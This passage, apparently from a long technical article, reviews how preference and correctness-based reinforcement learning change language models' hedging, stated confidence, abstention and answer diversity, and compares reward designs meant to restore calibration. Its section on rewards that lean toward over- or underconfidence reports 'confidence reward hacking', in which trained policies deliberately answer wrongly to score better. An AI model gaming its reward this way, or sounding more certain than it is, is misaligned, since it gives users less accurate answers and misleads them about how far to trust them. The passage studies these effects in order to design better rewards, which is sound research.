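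The first model could also have become more accurate during training. If it now gets 90 of 100 answers right and hedges five, one of which is correct, then 89 of its 95 plain answers are right. At 94%, they are more reliable than before, even though most of the hedges are gone.

| Model | Plain answers right | Wrong answers without a hedge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges marked errors | 83% → 62% | 10 → 36 | 0.79 → 0.54 |
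| Hedges were uninformative | 60% → 60% | 24 → 38 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Hedges marked errors, accuracy rose to 90% | 83% → 94% | 10 → 6 | 0.79 → 0.69 |

The AUROC column treats a hedge as low confidence and a plain statement as high confidence. AUROC falls in the last row because hedges mark only four of the ten remaining errors, down from 30 of 40. A count of hedges would not show any of these differences, since every model goes from 40 hedges to five.

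Real hedges seem to carry some information. In the multiple-choice test by Zhou and colleagues, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, which is much less often than boosted answers and little better than random guessing among four options. That is closer to the first model than to the second. However, the test used chat models from 2023, and most of the hedges came from models that had been told to hedge. Zhou and colleagues also compared base, fine-tuned and RLHF models, but they counted the markers without separating right answers from wrong ones, so the comparison can't show whether the hedges that disappeared had marked errors.

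Most research on calibration before and after training measures token probabilities or stated confidence instead of wording.

### Token probabilities

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after training with PPO.

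Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had already found poor calibration in RLHF policies in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and had largely corrected it with a single temperature setting. The temperature $T$ divides the scores $z_i$ from which a model computes its probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives one option 80% and the other 20%, and training then doubles all its scores. The probabilities become 94% and 6%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities. If training only sharpened the probabilities, the model has lost no information that would help identify its errors. But someone has to check answers to choose the temperature, and the correction doesn't add hedges to the answers users read.

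Tomihari's analysis of how updates spread between contexts also suggests why reinforcement learning sharpens probabilities. The policy learns from its own samples, which consist mostly of tokens it already gives high probability. When a sample gets a positive reward, the update makes those tokens even more likely, including in other contexts that the model represents similarly. The average cosine similarity between representations of different samples was 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 would mean they all point in the same direction. The argument covers only part of each update and doesn't predict how much confidence will rise.

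### Stated confidence after PPO

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence RLHF models stated was better calibrated than their token probabilities, which made stated confidence look like a way around this problem. Their comparison shows which measure is better calibrated after training, but not whether training made either one worse.

Leng and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuned models before and after PPO on six sets of questions. They summarize the result as higher ECE and lower AUROC, but their figures are more mixed. Llama 3 8B answered each set both directly and with step-by-step reasoning, and its ECE fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. When Mistral 7B answered directly, its ECE rose on five of the six sets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

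The lower ECE doesn't mean that Llama became more modest. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding accuracy back to ECE then gives the average confidence:

| Llama 3 8B, before → after PPO | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, step by step | 0.55 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.26 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| CommonsenseQA, direct | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
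| TruthfulQA, direct | 0.41 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.87 → 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA, step by step | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.86 → 0.88 |

The sum rose in all 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine where ECE fell. So PPO probably raised Llama's average confidence a little every time, and ECE fell wherever accuracy rose more than confidence did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model was almost fully confident both before and after PPO, so its ECE fell only because it solved more problems.

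AUROC is a better test of whether stated confidence helps a reader find errors. It fell in five of the six comparisons with direct answers and rose in five of the six with step-by-step reasoning. All the values were below 0.68, so Llama's stated confidence was a weak guide both before and after PPO.

### Rewards for correct answers alone

Reasoning models often train on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no preference labels. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured what this does to stated confidence. They trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, and another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. The reward ignored confidence, and the researchers asked for a number only when they tested the models. They tested each copy on its own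 kind of task and on several other sets of questions:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Other tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Other tasks | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

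On the tasks used for training, ECE fell because accuracy rose so much. On the other tasks, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse. AUROC fell in every row. For the model trained on HotpotQA, accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00 on both kinds of test, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer, and readers could no longer use that confidence to spot the wrong ones.

Isha Puri, a lead author, told MIT EECS that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. This is true for AUROC and for ECE on unfamiliar tasks, but not for ECE on the training tasks. The size of the harm also depends on the prompt. When Damani and colleagues had the HotpotQA model analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, its ECE on other tasks was 0.39, close to the base model's 0.40.

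The reward itself doesn't pay for overconfidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, analyze rewards that can depend on the stated confidence $c$. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

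$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

With $f(c) = 1$ and $g(c) = 0$, the expected reward is $p$, whatever confidence the model states. A model that is right 30% of the time gets the same expected reward whether it states 100% or 30% confidence. By Tan and colleagues' definition, this reward favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, though they place it at the overconfident end of a range because it is the limit of a series of rewards that increasingly favor overconfidence.

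So this reward doesn't constrain stated confidence, and something else must raise it toward 100%. The sharpening that Tomihari describes may be one cause, if it also affects the stated number. Preference training can also raise stated confidence directly, since the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to responses that stated higher confidence.

The HotpotQA model's token probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones after its stated confidence had stopped doing so. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each final answer. This average had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for the stated confidence. It ranked answers fairly well but greatly overstated how likely they were to be right, with an ECE of 0.36. The researchers attribute the overstatement to the model usually settling on an answer during its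 reasoning, so that the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 by the time it writes them.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60 on the other tasks, and 0.52 on mathematics for the model trained on mathematics. The results show that the two measures can differ widely after training, but Damani and colleagues don't give the same figures for the base model, so they don't rule out that training made token probabilities worse. The results contrast with the pattern from 2023, when stated confidence was the better measure.

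Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence during a GRPO run that rewarded correct mathematics. Average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. They measured overconfidence by computing ECE over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.31 to 0.36, so confidence grew faster than accuracy.

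The paper doesn't specify which kind of confidence it tracked in this experiment. It defines token-based confidence as the probability of a whole response, which is the product of all its token probabilities. For a long solution, that product would be far below 0.88, so the figures more likely refer to the final answer alone or to a number the model stated.

A reward for correctness gives a policy no credit for keeping its probabilities spread out, but a policy that splits its probability evenly between two correct responses earns as much as one that always gives the same correct response. Ma and colleagues also argue that this reward forces the policy to put all its probability on a single correct response, which overstates the result. They add that sharp probabilities learned on training problems extend to similar new problems, where the favored response may be wrong.

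### Loss of abstention

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive zero reward, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how training with such a reward affects abstention. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 contest mathematics problems, then gave them unanswerable questions, such as problems with a key number missing. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

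Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one test before training and on 8% after. Abstention became less common in all four models, but it was already uncommon, so for most of them the drop was small in percentage points.

Song and colleagues then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each trained model abstained:

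| Model | Word problems: ordinary training | Word problems: 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: ordinary training | Factual questions: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The three larger models could evidently learn to abstain once abstaining earned a reward. Their accuracy on answerable mathematics problems mostly fell by five points or less, though it fell by ten points on one small test. So these models could tell many answerable problems from unanswerable ones.

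The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. All five tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so a model that abstains on 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also abstain on many that it could answer. Detecting that a problem lacks a number also differs from detecting a gap in the model's own knowledge, and a model could learn to do the first but still invent the date a canal opened.

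Training can also produce far too much abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of search agents (models that look things up before answering), reports that adding unanswerable questions led an agent trained from scratch to refuse 52.2% of the time. An agent with a "cold start", which usually means supervised examples before reinforcement learning, by contrast kept answering questions that had no answer.

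A fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led the agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, refusing earns more on average whenever the chance of success is below 5%. An agent that has not yet learned to search well may fall below that threshold on most questions, and once it refuses everything, it gets no practice at answering.

### Answers that become more alike

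Researchers can also estimate uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question and checking how much they vary, as Liu and Cohan did. Preference optimization can undermine this method by making a model repeat the same answer, whether or not it is right.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured this in Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a version from each training stage. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped answers that had enough letter pairs in common:

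| Stage | Token entropy (nats) | Average number of groups among ten answers | Questions with all ten answers in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.175 | 9.28 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.055 | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| DPO | 0.776 | 8.01 | 4.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO together reduced token entropy by 34% from the base model's level. DPO alone reduced it by 26% from the fine-tuned model's level. Liu names DPO as the main cause of the growing similarity, but the table only partly supports this. Supervised fine-tuning removed 0.65 groups of answers per question, and DPO removed 0.62. DPO had a larger effect on the number of questions where all ten answers fell into one group, which rose from three to eight out of 200.

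The effect also varies greatly between models. After DPO and reinforcement learning, Tülu 3 gave ten matching answers to only one question in 200, and the average number of groups rose from 9.02 to 9.31. Qwen3-14B gave ten matching answers to 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for its base model. Qwen's developers did not publish the versions in between, so that difference reflects all training after pretraining.

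Answer length also affects how often answers match. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit from 40 tokens to 200 cut the share on which Qwen gave ten matching answers from 32% to 8%. Part of the drop comes from the matching method, because long answers with the same meaning have fewer letter pairs in common.

Uncertainty estimates that rely on variety among sampled answers fail when the answers are all the same. A common estimate puts matching answers into groups and calculates entropy from the share of answers in each group, instead of from token probabilities. Ten answers split evenly between two groups give an entropy of 0.69, and ten answers in one group give zero. The estimate is zero whether the repeated answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on such questions is exactly 0.5. Qwen3-14B gave ten matching answers to 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions. On those questions, the token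 entropy of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.603, so the token probabilities contained a little information that repeated sampling did not capture.

As with hedges, a drop in the number of distinct answers loses information only if the answers had varied more on questions the model got wrong. Qwen's base model averaged 9.26 groups out of a maximum of ten, and a method that rates nearly every question as uncertain can't single out the ones the model is likely to get wrong. Repeated sampling also did poorly on Qwen3-14B, with an AUROC of 0.548 on the full set of questions, compared with 0.599 for token entropy.

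Token entropy worked better on mathematics, reaching an AUROC of up to 0.724. But response length did better still, at 0.849, because the model tended to write more on problems it got wrong.

### What overconfident wording costs readers

Zhou and colleagues tested how readers respond to confident wording in a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Players chose whether to rely on each answer from an AI called Marvin or look it up later. They probably didn't know the capitals, so they had to judge the answers by Marvin's phrasing.

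In the first part, 25 people saw 106 questions, each with only the opening of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's". They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening contained a booster, and nearly as often when it was plain. When it contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. So when training removes a hedge and leaves a plain statement, readers are likely to treat the answer as certain, even without a booster.

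In the second part, three new groups of 25 each played 50 rounds and learned after every round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. In the calibrated group, Marvin boosted its right answers and hedged its wrong ones. In the overconfident group, it boosted five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the last 30. The underconfident group instead saw five right answers with hedges. The table gives the share of rounds in which players made the right choice:

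| Group | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

The calibrated group averaged 97% over the whole game. The underconfident group caught up once Marvin's wording became reliable, but the overconfident group never fully did.

Zhou and colleagues say the players in the overconfident group relied too much on Marvin. In the first 20 rounds, these players relied on 81% of boosted answers, although only 66% of those answers were correct. But under the game's scoring, relying on an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ points on average, or about a third of a point here. A player who couldn't tell which answers were wrong would have scored best by relying on all the boosted ones. The players lost points mainly because they could no longer identify the errors from Marvin's wording.

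The later mistakes may have come mostly from distrust. Players in the overconfident group relied on 9% of hedged answers, all of which were wrong. If half of Marvin's answers in the last 30 rounds were hedged, relying on them accounts for only about a third of the mistakes in those rounds. The rest would have come from players needlessly looking up correct answers. In that case, five confident errors would have made later boosters less useful to players, even though those boosters were accurate.

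The groups were small, and all the players were in the United States. Zhou and colleagues also left out the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude people who weren't trying, but this may have excluded some of the players most misled by the overconfident answers. The players also found out about each mistake immediately. People who use a chat assistant often never learn that an answer was wrong, so they might keep trusting the assistant for longer.

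The cost of losing hedges also depends on what an error costs. Suppose a reader relies on every plain answer and looks up every hedged one, with the same scoring as in the game. For the three models at the start of this section's examples, the scores before and after training would be:

| Model | An error costs 1 point | An error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges marked errors | 40 → 23 | 20 → −49 |
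| Hedges were uninformative | 12 → 19 | −36 → −57 |
| Hedges marked errors, accuracy rose to 90% | 40 → 83 | 20 → 71 |

When the penalty for an error is small, removing uninformative hedges helps the reader, because they had prompted needless checks of answers that were right 60% of the time. Those hedges had some value when an error loses three points, since even a check prompted at random prevents some errors.

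## Changing the reward so that expressed confidence tracks accuracy

A developer can correct a reward that favors confident answers by retraining the reward model, adjusting its scores during training, or grading the language model's stated confidence against known answers. Known answers give the most reliable signal, but most requests to a chat assistant have no known answer. Nearly all of these methods train the language model to state its confidence as a number when asked, so they may not change the wording of its ordinary answers.

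### Retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues designed PPO-M to reverse the preference for high confidence scores that they had found in reward models. As in their test of that preference, they made two copies of each response in existing preference pairs, one with a high score and one with a low score. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model with the loss

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,\text{high}) - r(y_c,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r,\text{low}) - r(y_r,\text{high})\big)$$

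The first term is small when the chosen response $y_c$ scores better with high confidence than with low, and the second is small when the reverse holds for the rejected response $y_r$. Each term compares two copies of the same response that differ only in the confidence number, so the loss can fall only through changes in how that number affects the score.

PPO-M needs no answer key because it treats the chosen response in each pair as the correct one. But a judge may reject a correct response for being rude or long. Where the datasets had quality scores, Leng and colleagues therefore dropped pairs whose scores were close. In mathematics, the responses in such pairs often reached the same answer in different ways.

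The loss trains the reward model to favor higher or lower confidence, but doesn't specify how high or low the confidence should be. Suppose the reward model can't distinguish the responses in a group, and judges chose 70% of them. The reward gap between high and low confidence that best fits those labels is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, in favor of high confidence. A policy then maximizes its reward by stating a high number for every response in the group, and nothing in the loss makes 7 out of 10 score better than 10 out of 10.

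When Llama 3 8B solved GSM8K problems step by step, PPO-M lowered ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The accuracy gain is relative to a control run that used the same prompts and the uncorrected reward model. A quarter of the single-turn prompts in both runs asked for a confidence score. The control run often made calibration worse than ordinary PPO did. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, ECE was 0.43 after ordinary PPO, 0.55 in the control run and 0.40 with PPO-M. This supports the diagnosis that the policy learns overconfidence from the reward model.

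When Llama answered without step-by-step reasoning, PPO-M gave it a lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six sets of questions, but AUROC rose on three and fell on three. Its stated confidence moved closer to its average accuracy but was not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement in ECE was also sometimes very small. On GSM8K, the model trained with PPO-M got 12% of the problems right and had an ECE of 0.84, so it must still have stated about 96% confidence on average.

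The same loss works with direct preference optimization (DPO). Leng and colleagues added the two confidence terms to the ordinary DPO loss and continued training a Mistral 7B model. AUROC rose in all 12 comparisons with the original DPO model. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19. Training on the same pairs without the confidence terms lowered ECE only to 0.35, so the terms account for most of the drop in ECE.

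General quality hardly changed. With Llama, PPO-M scored 8.05 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO. These results include no count of hedges in ordinary answers, so they don't show whether PPO-M makes a model say "I think" more often when it is unsure.

### Removing a hedging direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward model's penalty on hedging itself, without retraining the model. They used the model's activations, the list of numbers it computes for a response just before it outputs a score. They averaged the activations for hedged answers and for direct versions of the same answers, then took the difference between the two averages. Scaling that difference to length 1 gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that roughly represents hedging.

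The correction removes this direction from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ of every new response:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The dot product $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ measures how much of the activation lies along the hedging direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove. In an invented example with two-number activations, the direct answer has the activation (0, 3) and the hedged answer has (2, 3), so the hedging direction is (1, 0). If the score is the second number minus the first, the direct answer scores 3 and the hedged answer scores 1. With $\alpha$ at 1, the correction makes both activations (0, 3), so both answers score 3.

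Building the direction doesn't require an answer key either, because both versions contain the same answer. Fein and colleagues used 500 examples for each of three question sets and 1,172 for the fourth. The table shows the results on other questions from the same sets. As before, the penalty is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when only the correct answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Penalty before | Penalty after | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong, after |
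|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 47.1–76.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 59.7–69.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 49.6–82.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 57.2–80.4% |
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | −3.6 | 43.6–48.9% |

The adjustment nearly eliminated the penalty in the three 8-billion-parameter models and slightly overcorrected it in the other two. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

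The corrected reward models still responded to hedges. The top Skywork model preferred the direct version of the correct answer 65% of the time on MMLU questions it ranked correctly, but only 34% of the time on those it ranked wrongly. Before the correction, both figures were close to 100%. Removing the average effect of a hedge apparently exposed a weaker effect that depends on how accurately the reward model ranks answers. But the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B still preferred direct answers 61% of the time on mathematics questions it ranked wrongly.

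The correction might also favor unnecessary hedges. Fein and colleagues found 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where the original and corrected reward models preferred different responses. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The responses the corrected models preferred averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the others. The ratings don't show whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

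The best strength for stated confidence varied widely between models. For the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B, the rank correlation between the best-rewarded confidence label and the model's success rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with $\alpha$ at 1 but fell to 0.01 with $\alpha$ at 1.5. For the Llama version, an $\alpha$ of 1 already cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Choosing the strength therefore does require questions with known answers.

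Fein and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results don't show how the correction would affect a trained policy. In theory, if the corrected reward neither favored nor penalized hedges, the optimal policy would hedge as often as the reference model. It would keep the hedging learned in supervised fine-tuning, including hedges unrelated to what the model knows. The correction could also move the bias to another feature, as the length penalty may have done.

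### Adjusting the score during training

PPO-C, the other method from Leng and colleagues, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line from a response, scores the rest, and compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(c - 0.5)$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, two responses that score 2 and 0 without their confidence lines would receive:

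| Score without confidence | Reward at 90% confidence | Reward at 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (above average) | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 (below average) | −0.8 | 0.8 |

PPO-C increases the reward for a high-confidence response that scores above a running average and reduces it for one that scores below. This method needs no answer key, but scoring above average is only a loose substitute for being correct. The average covers all prompts, so a wrong answer can score above it if the question is of a kind that usually scores well. And if the reward model misses a factual error, PPO-C rewards the policy for being confident about it.

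The formula also rewards extreme confidence scores more than calibrated ones. Suppose a policy's response has a 70% chance of scoring 1 above the average and a 30% chance of scoring 1 below. The expected adjustment is $0.8\,(c-0.5)$, which is 0.16 at 70% confidence and reaches its maximum of 0.40 at 100%.

PPO-C still lowered ECE more than PPO-M in many of the tests with Llama. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, ECE was 0.05 with PPO-C, 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.17 with ordinary PPO. The policy may not have reached the extremes, because most of the training prompts didn't ask for confidence.

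*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) later tested both methods on TriviaQA, with less encouraging results. ECE was 0.33 for PPO-M and 0.36 for PPO-C, compared with 0.35 for Llama 3 8B Instruct when it simply stated its confidence. AUROC was 0.53 for PPO-M, below the instruct model's 0.59. PPO-M was also less accurate than the instruct model (57% against 63%), so the methods may not explain the whole difference in calibration.

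### Scores that favor the true probability

With an answer key, a developer can grade the stated confidence directly, but the form of the grade matters. Forecasters have long used the squared, or Brier, score. A forecast of $c$ loses $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$-\big[p\,(1-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2\big] = -(c-p)^2 - p\,(1-p)$$

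The stated confidence appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when $c = p$ and negative otherwise. Stating the true probability therefore gives the highest expected score.

The logarithmic score gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its expected value and slope are

$$S(c) = p \ln c + (1-p)\ln(1-c), \qquad \frac{dS}{dc} = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

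The slope is positive when $c$ is below $p$, zero at $c = p$ and negative above it, so honesty is again best. Statisticians call scores with this property proper scoring rules. The table compares them with the expected adjustment in PPO-C for an answer that is 70% likely to be right, treating "above average" as "right":

| Stated confidence | PPO-C adjustment | Squared score | Logarithmic score |
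|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.16 | **−0.21** | **−0.61** |
| 90% | 0.32 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | **0.40** | −0.30 | Minus infinity |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more than the squared score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 4.6 points under the logarithmic score, compared with 0.98 under the squared score.

If either score is the only reward, a policy can get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence every time. When stated confidence equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct, the squared score averages $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.25 for an answer that is 50% likely to be right and zero for one that is certain to be wrong. The reward must therefore also favor correct answers.

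### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues solve this by adding one point for a correct answer to the squared score. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the policy reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and then state a number. The expected reward simplifies to

$$p - (c-p)^2 - p\,(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The policy maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest probability $p$ of being correct and setting its stated confidence $c$ equal to $p$. A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.09 if stated at 30% confidence and −0.40 if stated at 100%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets zero. RLCR therefore encourages a policy to attempt hard questions and state low confidence when it is guessing, whereas a reward for correctness alone does not depend on the stated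 confidence.

The two rewards produced similar accuracy and very different calibration. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B after training with the correctness reward and after RLCR:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Other tasks | 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.67 |
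| Mathematics | Other tasks | 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.60 |

AUROC rose in every row, so RLCR did more than lower all the confidence scores. It also compared well with an alternative that takes more compute, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model estimates how likely the first one's answer is to be correct. The best of these second models had a higher AUROC than RLCR on mathematics (0.78), but they did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks.

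The reward affects calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty does. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Calibration on unfamiliar tasks is still poor in absolute terms. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. When only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%, but on unfamiliar tasks it often did. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples before RLCR improved calibration on tasks outside mathematics to an ECE of 0.18. However, accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

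Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the incentive to give wrong answers by training only the model's confidence. The model first answers a question, and training treats that answer as fixed text. The model then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and PPO rewards only those tokens, using the logarithmic scoring rule. The method clips the corresponding probability slightly away from 0 and 1 so that a single error can't produce an infinite penalty.

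"Rewarding Doubt" reports that training Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA substantially improved its calibration, and that the improvement carried over to commonsense and medical questions without further training. The method suits a developer who is satisfied with a model's answers and wants only better confidence scores. Unlike RLCR, it can't teach the model to reason better.

Both methods need an answer key, and the check against it can be wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a TriviaQA answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer (F1 score) exceeds 0.5. "17 November 1859" would pass as the opening date of the Suez Canal, because two of its three words match the correct date, "17 November 1869". Training on such a check calibrates the model's confidence to the answers the check accepts, which may include some false ones.

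### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

The July 2026 comparison by Tan and colleagues tested many combinations of correctness and confidence rewards. With $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, honesty can be optimal at every probability only if

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

for every $p$. They also require the expected reward for an honest answer to rise with $p$. When that fails, a policy may do better by answering wrongly on purpose, which they call confidence reward hacking.

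Such hacking happens in training. With the squared or logarithmic score alone, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell to almost zero on all four datasets. Adding a point for correctness isn't always enough to prevent it. If the squared score counts double, an honest answer earns $2p^2 - p$ on average, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 50%. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, this reward reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The policy had apparently given up mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong. The same reward barely reduced accuracy on one of the mathematics datasets but brought it to nearly zero on another.

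Rewards that pass both conditions can still differ in which mistakes they punish more. The table shows how much expected reward a policy loses by misstating its confidence when the true probability is 70%, calculated from the formulas in the paper:

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
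| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Under the hybrid reward, a right answer earns $c$ and a wrong one earns $c + \ln(1-c)$. Overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the expected reward nearly three times as much as understating it by 20, so a policy that can't estimate its own accuracy precisely should err toward lower confidence. Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards from those that favor overconfidence to those that favor underconfidence. The trained models mostly followed this order, and those trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident. One model on one mathematics dataset was an exception, which the researchers attribute to many badly formatted answers.

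A developer could use this to choose whether a model errs toward overconfidence or caution. The hybrid might suit a medical assistant, since an overconfident mistake can do more harm than needless caution. The choice can also affect accuracy. On a dataset of hard mathematics problems, the hybrid reduced accuracy on the easiest group from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly. One possible cause is that it gives little reward for improving on hard problems. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly, its average reward is 0.05 under the hybrid, 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under the correctness reward. These experiments used models with only about two to four billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

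The squared score also connects these rewards to the test that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which each question comes with a confidence target and a wrong answer loses more points when the target is higher. Suppose the target $t$ is random, with probability density $2(1-t)$, and the model answers only when its stated confidence $c$ exceeds the target. A right answer then scores $1-(1-c)^2$ on average and a wrong one $-c^2$, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Stating one confidence is therefore equivalent to deciding, for every possible penalty, whether to answer.

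### Training hedges in prose

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) moves from numerical confidence to confidence expressed in words. It aims for "faithful" calibration, in which the confidence a model expresses matches the consistency of its sampled answers. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer should sound confident by this standard, so faithfulness alone doesn't make confidence track accuracy. The reward therefore also includes terms for correctness, calibration against correct answers, and format, so training needs an answer key.

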